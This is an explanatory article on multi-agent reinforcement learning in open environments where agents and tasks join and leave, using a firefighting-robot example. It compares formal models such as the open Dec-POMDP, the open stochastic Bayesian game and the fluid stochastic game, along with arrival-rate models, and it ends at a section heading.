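# Multi-agent learning when new agents can join, and formal models of entrants

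## What is an open multi-agent environment?

An open multi-agent environment is one in which agents can join or leave while others are already acting. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a piece of software, or sometimes a person. Wireless networks, ride-hailing fleets, and most workplaces are open in this sense because devices, drivers, and workers come and go. Research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in one another's presence, has mostly dealt with closed environments, where the same agents stay from start to finish.

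Wildfire suppression is a common example. In the version from the OASYS (open agent systems) research project, a team of robots has to put out fires of different sizes without communicating or having planned together. Some fires are too large for any robot alone. Each robot carries a limited amount of suppressant and leaves the area to refill when it runs out, and new squads may arrive to help with a difficult fire. If a new squad comes from another maker, the robots already there have never worked with these machines and have no information about how they choose which fire to fight.

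### Reinforcement learning, alone and in company

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which for the robots means where the fires are, how fiercely they burn and how much suppressant is left in each tank. The agent takes an action, such as spraying a fire or waiting. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. A robot usually cannot see the whole state (the level in its neighbour's tank is hidden, for instance), so its policy works from what it has observed so far.

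What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *PLATO*, a paper on a learning method for open systems, use the standard form. Agent $i$ looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i^t ,$$

where $R_i^t$ is its reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29.

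With several agents, the next state and the rewards depend on what all of them do. The agents may share one reward, as when every robot in a firefighting team receives the same reward for each fire that goes out. They may also have separate rewards, as in another of the OASYS examples, where ride-hailing drivers each earn from their own passengers and compete for fares.

Suppose a large fire is worth 10 to the team if two robots fight it and nothing if only one does, while a small fire is worth 3 and needs one robot. Robot A should go to the large fire if it expects robot B there with a probability above 0.3, because 10 × 0.3 = 3, and otherwise it should take the small one. A's best response, meaning the policy with the highest expected reward against a given policy of the others, thus depends on both B's policy and whether B is there at all. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Communication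 in Open Multiagent Systems*, which also uses the wildfire example, states that an agent has to reason about whether its peers are present before it can predict what they will do.

### Closed and open, and three things that can change

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) reviews how agents predict one another's behaviour. Nearly all the methods it surveys assume a closed system, in which the number of agents stays constant and all of them start at the same time. In an open system, agents may enter and leave at any point, "without necessarily notifying other agents". Whether they give notice matters a lot in practice, because if a robot announced over the radio that its tank was empty, A could simply remove it from its plans.

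The active set is the set of agents present at a given time step. An entrant is an agent that joins after the interaction has begun, and an incumbent is an agent already present when an entrant joins. Agent openness is change in the active set over time.

Tasks can also appear and disappear, which is called task openness. For example, lightning may start a new fire, or an old one may burn out. This changes what the robots can sensibly do, since they can fight a fire on the north ridge only while one is burning there. Under frame openness, which OASYS and some other sources call type openness, agents stay but their abilities or goals change. OASYS gives the examples of a robot that loses abilities through damage and an office worker who takes on new responsibilities after a promotion.

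Agent openness and frame openness can look alike. If a helicopter leaves and a ground robot replaces it, the team can carry less suppressant than before, and the same is true if the helicopter stays but springs a leak. OASYS distinguishes the two by whether an individual agent has changed. The leak changes an agent that stays on the team, whereas the replacement may leave every agent as it was. This matters to the incumbents because what they have learned about the leaking helicopter's habits may still hold, but they have learned nothing about the newcomer.

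Researchers have studied agent openness more than the other kinds, according to Saleh Abadi and colleagues, who address it together with task openness and leave frame openness to future work. There is now a regular competition for open environments, MOASEI (the Methods for Open Agent Systems Evaluation Initiative). Its latest report, *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (2026), describes a wildfire track with changing agents and tasks, a network-defence track with changing agents and a ride-sharing track with changing tasks. The organisers also added a bonus wildfire track with frame openness in 2026.

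### Temporary absence and permanent turnover

Agent openness includes both temporary absence and turnover. A robot that leaves to refill is temporarily absent, because the same robot will return. Turnover occurs when agents leave for good, like a squad reassigned to another region, or join for the first time, like the squad from another maker.

*Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues, 2016) covers firefighting units that leave and may come back, but no new unit ever joins. The planning unit has a model of how each neighbour behaves, treats an absent neighbour as one that does nothing, and infers absence from how the fire changes. Suppose units A and B are fighting an intense fire, and A expects it to weaken but it doesn't. This would be unlikely if B were still spraying, so A assigns a higher probability to B having left. That probability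 rises with each further step without progress, until A does better to join another unit at a different fire. When B returns, A infers this from a sudden drop in the fire's intensity.

The method has two acknowledged limits. A reacts late because it must first see something go wrong, so it also learns how fast B uses up suppressant and predicts when B will leave. A also cannot tell an absent neighbour from one that is present but deliberately idle, though this hardly matters for planning as long as the idle neighbour is friendly.

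None of this is easy to apply to turnover. A can recognise B's return because A already has a model of B. When a robot from another maker arrives, A has to work out what kind of agent it is, and it can't do that by counting who is present, however carefully. The threshold of 0.3 calculated above still applies, but A has no record from which to estimate the probability to compare with it.

### From software design to decision making

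The idea of openness began in software engineering, as a property of a system's design. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that in 2001 Shehory defined openness as the possibility of adding agents to those that first made up the system. Soon afterwards, Calmet and colleagues described an open society as one that admits new agents with no definite goal, or with goals of little relevance to the society. Other definitions also cover departure. *A generic model for representing openness in multi-agent systems* (Hattab and Lejouad Chaari, 2021) cites Vercouter (2000) for a definition that covers the addition, removal and evolution of members, and Valckenaers and colleagues (2007) for one that covers entering and leaving.

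Jamroga, Męski and Szreter (2013), in *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a way to measure openness as a design property. They define a system's degree of openness as the smallest number of changes needed in the rest of its model to make it work as intended again after an agent is added or removed. A perfectly open system scores zero. They test the measure on a cryptography puzzle in which diners find out whether one of them has paid the bill without exposing who it was. If every pair of diners needs a private channel, adding one person to a table of $n$ takes $10n + 54$ changes. If the diners announce their results to the whole table, it takes 54 changes regardless of $n$. In a third version, the diners find their own neighbours before they start, and adding a newcomer takes no changes. Jamroga and colleagues argue that the step from 54 to zero matters more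 than the numbers suggest, because any number above zero means that somebody has to work out a correct procedure for letting the newcomer in.

They also noticed that openness depends on the kind of agent joining. Their model of trains sharing a tunnel should accommodate an extra train easily, but not necessarily an extra controller. Similarly, a firefighting team may find it easier to add a tenth robot of a familiar type than a first robot of an unfamiliar one.

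Around the same time, Jumadinova and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, measured openness as the rate at which agents and tasks join and leave. A system that is easy to join may still see hardly any arrivals. The rate describes the running system rather than its design, and it is closer to what a learning agent has to cope with. By the time of the survey by Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023), *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems*, the emphasis had moved to the agents' own choices. The survey treats agent, task and type openness as conditions that call for different ways of modelling and deciding from those used for planning and learning in closed environments. Even if a system is perfectly open in the sense of Jamroga and colleagues, needing no code changes when new agents join, the existing agents may not know how to respond to the newcomers.

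### Ad hoc teamwork

The nearest established research problem is ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent cooperates with teammates it has not trained with and does not control. Stone and colleagues set out the problem in 2010. Albrecht and Stone illustrate it with a pickup player who joins an established football team with no chance to agree on anything beforehand.

Their survey describes two solutions from robot football. Bowling and McCracken (2005) gave the pickup player a book of known plays. The player watches its new team, scores each play by how well it fits what the others are doing, and takes the open role in the play that fits best. Barrett and Stone (2015) had the player learn a good policy for each of several teams. When it joins an unfamiliar team, it estimates which past team the new one most resembles and uses the policy it learned for that team. Both methods assume that the new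 team is reasonably like something the player already knows and that the team is trying to win.

In the usual version of ad hoc teamwork, the learner is the entrant, and no other agent joins or leaves after it arrives. In open ad hoc teamwork, other agents can come and go. Rahman and colleagues studied the open version in 2021 using graph neural networks, which accept a varying number of teammates as input. The incumbents in an open team also have to cooperate with entrants they did not train with, as the robots on the fire line do when the squad from another maker joins them.

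### Entrants that mean harm

So far we have assumed that the squad has come to put out fires. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) questioned this assumption in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, which they presented at a workshop on adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on learning systems. They had in mind infrastructure such as power networks, where plants belonging to different allied organisations might have to coordinate without having trained together.

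Fujimoto and colleagues criticise research on ad hoc teamwork for assuming full cooperation, and they name a single earlier exception, by Shafipour and Fallah in 2021. When agents share a goal, an agent can treat a partner's odd behaviour as a convention to learn or a weakness to make up for, and in either case it should adapt to the partner. If the group includes an adversary, adapting may be what the adversary wants. Fujimoto and colleagues add that the adversary need not be an obvious outsider, since it might secretly control the policy of one of the team's own members. They also think evaluation would be difficult, because an agent may have to act differently with an adversary than with a partner of low skill, and researchers would have to define success when some members are probably working against the group.

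They doubt that extending existing methods will be enough, and they ask for a formal account of openness, that is, of how new agents enter the group. Where adversaries may be among the newcomers, the description of the environment should include three further things:

1. the distribution of new adversarial agents that enter the group;
2. the diversity of the adversaries;
3. a reward function that accounts for the number and types of adversaries.

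For the fire line, the first item would be how often saboteurs turn up and how many there are. The second would be whether they all block the same road or each do damage in a different way. The third seems to address the worry about evaluation. A team that saves half the forest despite having two saboteurs may have done better than one that saves two thirds with none, but a reward that counts only trees would score it lower.

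The paper is a short proposal that reports no experiments. It lists the three requirements in one sentence, without notation or a method for meeting any of them. Its evidence that newcomers expose the brittleness of trained agents comes from earlier work by others, chiefly a 2019 study of adversarial policies by Gleave and colleagues. The list is useful as a specification of what is missing, but its first item is too narrow. Incumbents can't tell in advance which entrants are adversaries, so to judge how suspicious to be of one, they also need to know how common harmless entrants are.

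An entrant is adversarial if its behaviour is chosen to lower the incumbents' reward, and benign otherwise. This distinction depends on the purpose of the behaviour, regardless of how much damage it does. The behaviour may be chosen by the entrant itself or by whoever built or controls it, so a hijacked teammate counts as adversarial.

The clear cases are a competent newcomer that helps and a saboteur that lets the forest burn. Other entrants fall between these and do harm without aiming to. An unskilled robot with a bad heat sensor sprays the wrong hillside. A selfish robot, whose maker earns a fee for each fire extinguished, takes all the small fires and never helps with the large one. Hattab and Lejouad Chaari, reporting work by Artikis and colleagues, write that an agent in an open system may break the rules to reach its own goal or fail to follow them for reasons beyond its control.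 Both robots are benign under the definition, regardless of how much forest burns as a result.

A selfish entrant is harmless only if it can gain without the incumbents losing. The robot that collects fees can do so, because its reward doesn't depend on the others doing badly. In the network-defence example from OASYS, attackers and defenders compete for control of the same computers, and an attacker increases its own reward by reducing the defenders', so a self-interested entrant is also adversarial. The attackers in that example also sometimes leave the network and return later to avoid detection. To a defender, these absences may look much like those of a fellow defender whose machine is down for repair.

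## How can a formal model let the set of agents change?

The standard model of several agents acting at once, the partially observable stochastic game, has no way to leave an agent out. Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026), in *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build it from these components:

- $\mathcal{I} = \{1, \dots, N\}$, the agents;
- $\mathcal{S}$, the states of the environment;
- $\mathcal{A}_i$ and $\mathcal{O}_i$, the actions agent $i$ can take and the observations it can receive;
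- $\mathcal{T}$, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action (the list of what every agent does);
- $\mathcal{Z}_i$, the observation function, from which agent $i$ draws what it sees;
- $\mathcal{R}_i$, the reward of agent $i$ for each state and joint action;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor.

In a model with three firefighting robots, each robot can spray a large fire, spray a small one or wait. A joint action lists one action per robot, such as (large, large, wait), so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 joint actions. For each state and joint action, the transition function gives the probability of each next state. If robot 3 leaves, the other two choose among nine pairs of actions, and the transition function is not defined for any of them. The reward functions take the same input, so they are undefined too. The observation functions,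 however, still produce observations for robot 3 after it has left.

The usual definition of a stable outcome also runs into trouble. A joint policy $\pi$, meaning one policy for each agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. If $V^i(\pi; s)$ is agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$ when everyone follows $\pi$, this requires

$$V^i(\pi; s) \ge V^i(\pi'^i, \pi^{-i}; s)$$

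for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi'^i$, where $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of the others. The condition applies to every agent in every state, and it is unclear what it means for a robot that is away refilling.

All this happens because the closed model uses one list $\mathcal{I}$ both for the agents that could ever take part and for those acting now. Most open models keep the list for all potential agents and add an active set for the current ones. These models differ in what changes the active set and in what the agents know about one another.

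### The open Dec-POMDP

A Dec-POMDP (decentralized partially observable Markov decision process) is the cooperative case, in which all agents receive the same reward but each sees only its own observations. Cohen, Dibangoye and Mouaddib published an open version in 2017. Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, a paper on training teams with central guidance that they later lose, set it beside the closed model. In the open version, $\mathcal{N}$ is a finite population and $\mathcal{I}$ now stands for the collection of active sets that can occur, which Cohen and colleagues call coalitions. Each agent still has its own actions and observations. One function, the dynamics model, replaces the transition and observation functions:

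$$\phi(s', \mathbf{o}', I' \mid \mathbf{a}, s, I) .$$

The transition function gives the probability of the next state $s'$, observations $\mathbf{o}'$ and active set $I'$, given the current state $s$, the active set $I$ and its members' actions $\mathbf{a}$. The shared reward $r$ depends on the state and these actions, and $b_0$ is a joint distribution over the starting state and active set. The agents maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards over $T$ steps, though *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on working out what each robot contributed, uses a discount factor in the model.

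For the fire line, let robots 1 and 2 be the local team and robot 3 the newcomer from another maker. The population is {1, 2, 3}, which has eight possible active sets:

| Active sets | Joint actions in each |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 27 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 9 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 3 |
| the empty set | 1 (nobody acts) |

A modeller can leave out some sets, such as the empty set if the fire service never leaves the area unattended. With all eight sets included, there are 27 + 27 + 9 + 1 = 64 joint actions. This equals 4 × 4 × 4, as if each robot had a fourth option of being absent.

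In one possible version, each tank holds one load, so a robot leaves after spraying and comes back full one step later. Robot 3 has not yet arrived, and does so with a probability of 0.2 at each step. The state records the two fires, the three tanks and whether robot 3 has ever arrived. As before, the large fire is worth 10 and needs two robots, and the small one is worth 3.

Robots 1 and 2 start with full tanks. Robot 1 sprays the small fire while robot 2 waits, and the team earns a reward of 3. Robot 1 then leaves to refill, so the next active set is {2} with probability 0.8 and {2, 3} with probability 0.2. If robot 3 has joined, it and robot 2 can put out the large fire and earn another 10. Both then leave as robot 1 returns, and the active set becomes {1}.

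In this example, robot 1 left as a result of spraying, so the active set depends on the robots' actions. The dynamics model allows this dependence but does not require it. *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that arrivals and departures are independent of the agents' policies and of the state transitions. That assumption may suit devices that drop off a network at random, but it would rule out robots that leave because they have emptied their tanks.

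An absent agent takes no action and receives no observation. In Saleh Abadi and colleagues' version, its history stays unchanged while it is away and continues when it returns. They also give agents no action for leaving, so an agent leaves only when its state forces it to. They say this choice suits their test environments, and a modeller could add such an action.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues also extend the model to tasks. They use the state to record which tasks are present, rather than a second collection of sets, because a task such as a fire does not act, observe or receive reward. Agents do all three, so their presence has to appear in the joint action, the observations and the reward.

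The open Dec-POMDP treats an entrant as a teammate that joins late. Solving it means choosing policies for the whole population in advance, so robot 3's policy was chosen to fit those of robots 1 and 2. Robots 1 and 2 learn who is present only through their observations, so they may not notice robot 3's arrival at once, but when they do, they know how it will behave. The model can therefore represent the arrival of the squad from another maker, but not the other robots' unfamiliarity with how that squad behaves.

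### The open stochastic Bayesian game

*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2021) represents unfamiliar teammates with a model called the open stochastic Bayesian game. The goal is to find a policy for only one agent, the learner. Every other agent has a type, hidden from the learner, that determines how it behaves. A footballer's type, for instance, might be a playing position and skill level.

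The model has a finite set $N$ of possible agents, a set $A$ of actions and a set $\Theta$ of types. A joint action is a set of (agent, action) pairs with at most one pair per agent, rather than a list with an entry for every agent. If only robots 1 and 3 are present, {(1, large), (3, small)} is a complete joint action. For the three robots there are 64 such sets, the same 64 as in the table above. Types are represented in the same way, by a set of (agent, type) pairs with one pair for each agent present.

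Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023), in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, write the transition function as

$$P : S \times \Theta_N \times A_N \to \Delta(S \times \Theta_N) ,$$

where $A_N$ and $\Theta_N$ are the possible sets of pairs and $\Delta$ stands for probability distributions. From the current state, types and actions, $P$ gives the odds of the next state and of who will be there with which type. It therefore handles entry, exit and the newcomer's type in a single draw. The 2021 version assumed that an agent keeps its type from entry to exit, but its transition function did not take the current types as an input, so it could not in general hold them fixed. The later version supplies that input.

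The learner chooses its action from the history of states and past actions. It can use that history to form a belief about types, and this gives robot 1 a way to estimate the probability it lacked when the unfamiliar squad arrived. Suppose robot 1 and robot 3 are alone on the line and robot 3 has one of two types. A helper goes to the large fire with a probability of 0.9, and a fee collector does so with a probability of 0.1. If robot 1 believes with probability $p$ that robot 3 is a helper, it expects company at the large fire with a probability of

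$$0.9p + 0.1(1 - p) = 0.1 + 0.8p .$$

The large fire is the better choice when the chance of company is above 0.3, which means $p$ is above 0.25. If robot 1 starts at $p = 0.5$ and then sees robot 3 go to a small fire, Bayes' rule lowers $p$ to 0.1. The chance of company next time falls to 0.18, so robot 1 should take a small fire too. The starting value of 0.5 has to come from the part of $P$ that determines who arrives.

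Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly asked for a distribution of entrants, a diversity of adversaries, and a reward that accounts for the number and types of adversaries. In this model, the distribution would go into $P$ and the diversity into $\Theta$, but the reward does not fit. The learner's reward depends only on the state and on the actions of those present, so it can vary with the number of robots, but it is the same for a saboteur and a clumsy robot that does the same things. Adding the types to the state would fix this, but the learner sees the state and would then see which robots are saboteurs.

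The partially observable version, which Rahman and colleagues added in 2023, can avoid this problem. The learner receives only an observation, whose probabilities depend on the state and on which teammates are present. A modeller could include types in the hidden state and let the reward depend on them. A teammate's type includes its sensors because, as Rahman and colleagues point out, robots from different factories may carry different ones.

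The original game defines a reward only for the learner. Teammates may have their own goals, but these appear only in how they act. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) gives each agent its own reward function and adds a graph of the relationships among the agents present. Like the original game, it starts from a set of all possible agents. It covers only cases where the state is visible.

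### The fluid stochastic game

In both of these models, existing agents don't decide whether a new agent enters, though their actions may influence it. In Sharma and colleagues' partially observable fluid stochastic game, an agent can decide to create another agent, as when a cell divides or a company spins off a division.

Two additions to the closed game let the set of agents change. An "alive" function $\mathcal{L}$ gives the set of agents present in each state, and each agent gains a "spawn" action, which adds an agent to that set. The list $\mathcal{I} = \{1, \dots, N\}$ now contains every agent that could ever be present, so $N$ is the maximum population. If $N$ agents are already present, spawning does not change the state.

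Spawning adds an agent only if it produces a new decision maker. Sharma and colleagues compare their fluid game with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and builds and loses units as it plays. A single policy controls all of AlphaStar's units, so a new unit does not add an agent. In the fluid game, the new agent acts on its own observations and may have its own reward function.

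In the paper's model, the set of agents changes only when an existing agent creates a new one. Sharma and colleagues leave removing agents to future work, and no agent can arrive from outside. Robot 3 could join the fire line if robot 1 called it in, which is a reasonable reading of "spawn", but it could not join uninvited. The model suits a group that decides its own size and is a poor fit for a group that strangers can join.

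### Turning the open game into a closed one

It is possible to rewrite the fluid game as a closed game with $N$ agents. The device is to keep absent agents on the list but give them nothing to decide. Chandrasekaran and colleagues treated absent firefighting units this way when planning for a single agent, and Sharma and colleagues apply the idea to the whole game. In state $s$, agent $i$ has the actions

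$$\mathcal{A}_i^+(s) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{A}_i & \text{if } i \in \mathcal{L}(s), \\ \{\text{do nothing}\} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The new transition function ignores the entries of absent agents and otherwise works like the old one. The new reward functions give an absent agent a reward of zero. Every joint action now has $N$ entries in every state, so the functions that failed when robot 3 left now receive a complete input. With robots 1 and 2 present, the nine pairs become nine triples, such as (large, large, do nothing). When an agent spawns another, the game moves to a state in which one more player can choose actions other than "do nothing".

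A robot that waits and a robot that is absent both do nothing, but the rewritten game distinguishes them. The waiting robot could have sprayed, and it receives whatever reward the step brings. The state also records whether a robot is waiting or absent. The robots may still be unable to tell the difference if they cannot see the state.

The same rewriting works for the open Dec-POMDP if the active set becomes part of the state and absent agents receive an empty observation. The result differs slightly from the original model, because a returning robot could count its empty observations to work out how long it had been gone, which it could not do if its history had paused.

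### Does an equilibrium exist?

Once the game is closed, older theorems apply to it. Sharma and colleagues use a 1964 theorem by Fink, which covers discounted stochastic games with finitely many players, states and actions. Fink uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that there is at least one combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, given the future returns that those same strategies lead to. The theorem allows the available actions to vary from state to state, which is necessary here because an absent agent has only one action in the rewritten game.

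The result is a stationary equilibrium, in which each agent's choice depends only on the current state. It may be mixed, meaning that agents choose at random with fixed probabilities. To return to the fluid game, Sharma and colleagues delete the strategies of absent agents in each state. This preserves the equilibrium because an absent agent has only one action and so cannot switch to another. They conclude that every partially observable fluid stochastic game has a stationary Nash equilibrium.

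The same proof should also cover games in which agents leave, because the rewriting treats a state with fewer agents as one in which more players have nothing to do.

However, the strategies in the proof depend on the state $s$, while the agents in the game have only their observations. In a one-step example with robots 1 and 2 on the fire line, a natural equilibrium strategy for robot 1 is to go to the large fire if robot 2 is present and to the small one otherwise. But in smoke and without a radio, robot 1 has to guess whether robot 2 is there, so it can't reliably follow this strategy. The proof therefore establishes the theorem only for agents that can see the state.

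The existence of an equilibrium also guarantees little. If both robots go to the small fire, the team earns 3. This is an equilibrium because one robot at the large fire achieves nothing, so neither can do better by switching alone. Going to the large fire together is also an equilibrium, and it would earn 10. The theorem does not establish which equilibrium learning agents will reach, or that they will reach either. Sharma and colleagues list convergence among the open questions.

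They prove a second result about subgame-perfect equilibria, which have to remain equilibria from every point at which a self-contained part of the game begins. This excludes empty threats. Suppose robot 1 threatens to stop work for good if robot 2 calls in a third robot. If robot 2 believes this, it never calls, and robot 1 never has to carry out the threat, so a Nash equilibrium can rest on it. But once the third robot had arrived, robot 1 would only hurt itself by stopping, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium rules the threat out. Sharma and colleagues show that such an equilibrium exists under three conditions:

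- the game ends after a fixed number of steps;
- all agents observe the joint action after each step;
- each agent remembers its own past actions and observations (perfect recall).

In Sharma and colleagues' proof, the agents who are present at each step move one at a time in a fixed order, but none of them sees the others' moves until the step is over. This turns the game into a finite tree. The proof starts with an equilibrium for the last step and works backwards to the first.

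These conditions are demanding for an entrant. The proof assumes that every agent knows the complete public history whenever it acts, so an agent created at step 50 must know what everyone did in the 49 steps before it existed. The proof also treats each step as the start of a self-contained game, which requires all agents to know which point the game has reached. Seeing one another's actions is not enough if the state is hidden and observations are private. A subgame-perfect equilibrium would still exist, as it does in any finite game with perfect recall, but few steps might begin a self-contained game, in which case subgame perfection would rule out few non-credible threats.

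### Entrants who are not on the list

The rewriting requires a maximum population and a list of the agents that could join. A modeller can set a high maximum, but the number of possible sets of active agents doubles with each possible agent, from 8 for three robots to 1,048,576 for twenty. If an agent's chance of arriving depends on which agents are already present, the modeller has to specify that chance across all of these sets.

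Raising the maximum number of agents does not help with an entrant that nobody foresaw. The list fixes each agent's possible actions, observations and reward, and the transition function has to cover the effects of those actions. If a helicopter arrives with a foam that none of the listed robots carries, no entry in the model describes it, even if fifteen places are free. An equilibrium of the listed game therefore doesn't specify what the robots should do after the helicopter arrives.

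The types in the open stochastic Bayesian game have the same limit, but the failure is harder to notice. Bayes' rule can only move belief among types that started with some probability. If robot 1 allows only for helpers and fee collectors, and a saboteur arrives that goes to small fires to waste its water there, robot 1 will become more and more confident that it has met a fee collector. Rahman and colleagues built a learning method on the model, called graph-based policy learning, that avoids a fixed list by representing types as vectors inferred from behaviour. They expect it to do well with unseen teammates that behave like ones already encountered, so its performance would depend on how much a newcomer differs from those teammates.

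One might read the entries on the list as slots rather than individuals, so that any newcomer can fill slot 3 when it is free. The ceiling then limits only how many agents are present at once. But if the model resumes an agent's old history on return, a newcomer would inherit the history of the slot's previous occupant. The model would have to clear the history and draw a new type whenever the occupant changes.

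### Models without a ceiling

*Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Open Multi-Coalition Games* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not use a fixed list of agents. It studies groups that compete with one another while the members of each group cooperate, such as power companies that each run several plants. Any number of plants may join at any time. Each is treated as new and given its own identifier, even if it has taken part before.

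One approach redefines the game whenever membership changes. In the interval between changes, the agents, their options and their costs stay the same. Each interval has its own Nash equilibrium, and the algorithm steers the agents towards the current one. Only an agent's neighbours in the communication network notice when it joins or leaves.

Suppose each company has one plant, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus total output. With two companies, each produces 4 in equilibrium and earns 16. When a third enters, each produces 3 and earns 9. Two incumbents that expected the entrant might have produced more, for instance, to make entry less attractive. They don't here, because each interval's equilibrium depends only on that interval. In the fluid game, by contrast, agents weigh how their actions change the future population, and they can do this only because the model lists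 the agents that might be in that population.

Lei and colleagues also restrict departures. A departing agent passes its information about the group's costs to its neighbours in the group, so it may not leave at the same moment as all of them. This works for a plant that closes in an orderly way, but a plant that fails without warning, or whose owner would rather not help, might pass on nothing.

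The models compare as follows:

| Model | Who decides entry | What the others know of an entrant | Whether rewards may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Dec-POMDP | The environment, possibly in response to the agents' actions | Its policy, which a planner chose together with theirs | No, all agents share one reward |
| Open stochastic Bayesian game | The environment, possibly in response to the agents' actions | That its type is in a given set; the learner has to infer which | The model includes only the learner's reward |
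| Fluid stochastic game | The agents already present, by spawning | Its possible actions and its reward function | Yes |
| Open multi-coalition game | Nobody in the model; entry is unrestricted | Nothing before it arrives | Yes, between groups; members of a group share an objective |

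## What must a model of arriving agents specify?

A transition function determines who is present at the next step, so an open model has room for any pattern of arrivals. In the fire-line example that pattern came down to one number: robot 3 arrived with a probability of 0.2 at each step. Fujimoto and colleagues asked for a distribution of entrants but did not spell out what belongs in it. A full account would cover:

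- when agents arrive;
- how many arrive at once;
- what type they are;
- what they already know;
- how long they stay;
- whether the incumbents see them arrive;
- whether any of this depends on what the incumbents do.

A modeller has to specify these together, because they are often related. If ten robots from one maker arrive at the same time and run the same software, what an incumbent learns about one of them probably holds for the rest. If ten robots arrive one at a time from ten different makers, the incumbents have to learn about each of them separately.

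### How many come and how long they stay

The simplest arrival rule keeps the group at a fixed size. In *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015), each player independently leaves with probability $p$ after each round, and a new player takes each vacant place. With 50 players and $p = 0.02$, an average of one player is replaced per round, and players stay for an average of 1/0.02 = 50 rounds. Nobody leaves in about 36% of rounds ($0.98^{50}$), and three or more players are replaced in about 8%.

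The average arrival rate alone doesn't determine this pattern. Suppose instead that in each round, with probability 0.1, a squad of ten replaces ten of the players at once. This still brings in one new player per round on average, but nothing changes in 90% of rounds. The incumbents have longer periods without change in which to learn, but more players are replaced at once when a change comes.

If the size of the group can vary, the rule for departures matters as much as the rule for arrivals. Suppose two agents arrive per round on average, and each agent present leaves with probability 0.1 per round. The population settles near 20, where arrivals and departures balance, because larger groups lose more than two agents per round on average and smaller ones fewer. Models often draw the number of arrivals from a Poisson distribution, which suits newcomers that decide to join independently of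 one another. With an average of two, about 14% of rounds have no arrivals and about 5% have five or more. The population then varies around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

*Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) mentions a Poisson rule in which the numbers of arrivals and departures per round each have a fixed average, whatever the population size. The only limit is that no more agents can leave than are present. If both averages are two, the population drifts, and nothing pulls it back to any particular size. A group that starts at 200 will typically be about 20 away from that size after 100 rounds and about 40 away after 400. If arrivals still average two but departures average one, the group grows by one agent per round on average, indefinitely.

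The second rule also makes the length of a stay depend on the size of the group. If two randomly chosen agents leave each round, a stay lasts about ten rounds in a group of 20 and about 100 in a group of 200. This might describe a site with a narrow exit, but it poorly describes robots that leave because their own tanks are empty, since doubling the number of robots should then double the number of departures.

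Agents may also choose whether to stay. Yang, Iyer and Frazier (2018), in *Mean Field Equilibria for Competitive Exploration in Resource Sharing Settings*, model agents that move between locations, such as ride-hailing drivers who choose a neighbourhood. Each of the $n$ drivers in a neighbourhood reconsiders at random moments, $\lambda$ times per unit of time on average. On each occasion the driver remains in the system with probability $\gamma$, and a driver who remains stays in the neighbourhood with probability $\xi(z,n)$, which can depend on demand $z$ and on the number of drivers there. Drivers therefore leave the neighbourhood at a total rate of

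$$\lambda n \left(1 - \gamma\, \xi(z,n)\right) .$$

If $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and every driver chooses to stay, each still leaves at a rate of 0.1, so two arrivals per unit of time again keep the number near 20. If only half choose to stay, the leaving rate is 0.55 and the same arrival rate keeps the number below four. In equilibrium, the arrival rate must also be consistent with these choices, because a driver who leaves one neighbourhood arrives in another. When drivers earn less with more drivers around, Yang and colleagues show that the equilibrium rule is to leave once the number of other drivers exceeds a threshold that depends on demand.

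Entry can similarly depend on the incumbents. *Variable Demand and Multi-commodity Flow in Markovian Network Equilibrium* (Yu, Calderone and colleagues, 2019) models a given number of newcomers arriving at each step. Each can leave immediately, so the number who take part depends on how crowded the others have made the good options.

### Known, fixed or arbitrary types

Models make assumptions of three strengths about newcomers' types. The strongest is that the agents know the distribution of types. In the last section, robot 1 started with a probability of 0.5 that robot 3 was a helper rather than a fee collector, so it could work out its best response before robot 3 acted. It then updated that probability using Bayes' rule.

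A weaker assumption is that types come from a fixed distribution that the agents do not know. Robot 1 can then estimate the distribution from experience. If 70 of the last 100 newcomers were helpers, it should start with a probability of about 0.7 that the next one is a helper, with a standard error of about 0.05. The estimate improves with each arrival if the distribution stays the same.

The weakest assumption is that types are arbitrary, so the next newcomer may have any type the model allows, and an opponent may even pick the worst type each time. A record of 100 arrivals may still be informative in practice, but it can't be used to prove anything about the next one. It is still possible to prove how the agents' results compare with a benchmark, such as the best they could have done had they known who was coming. Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos prove results of this kind.

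### Dynamic population games

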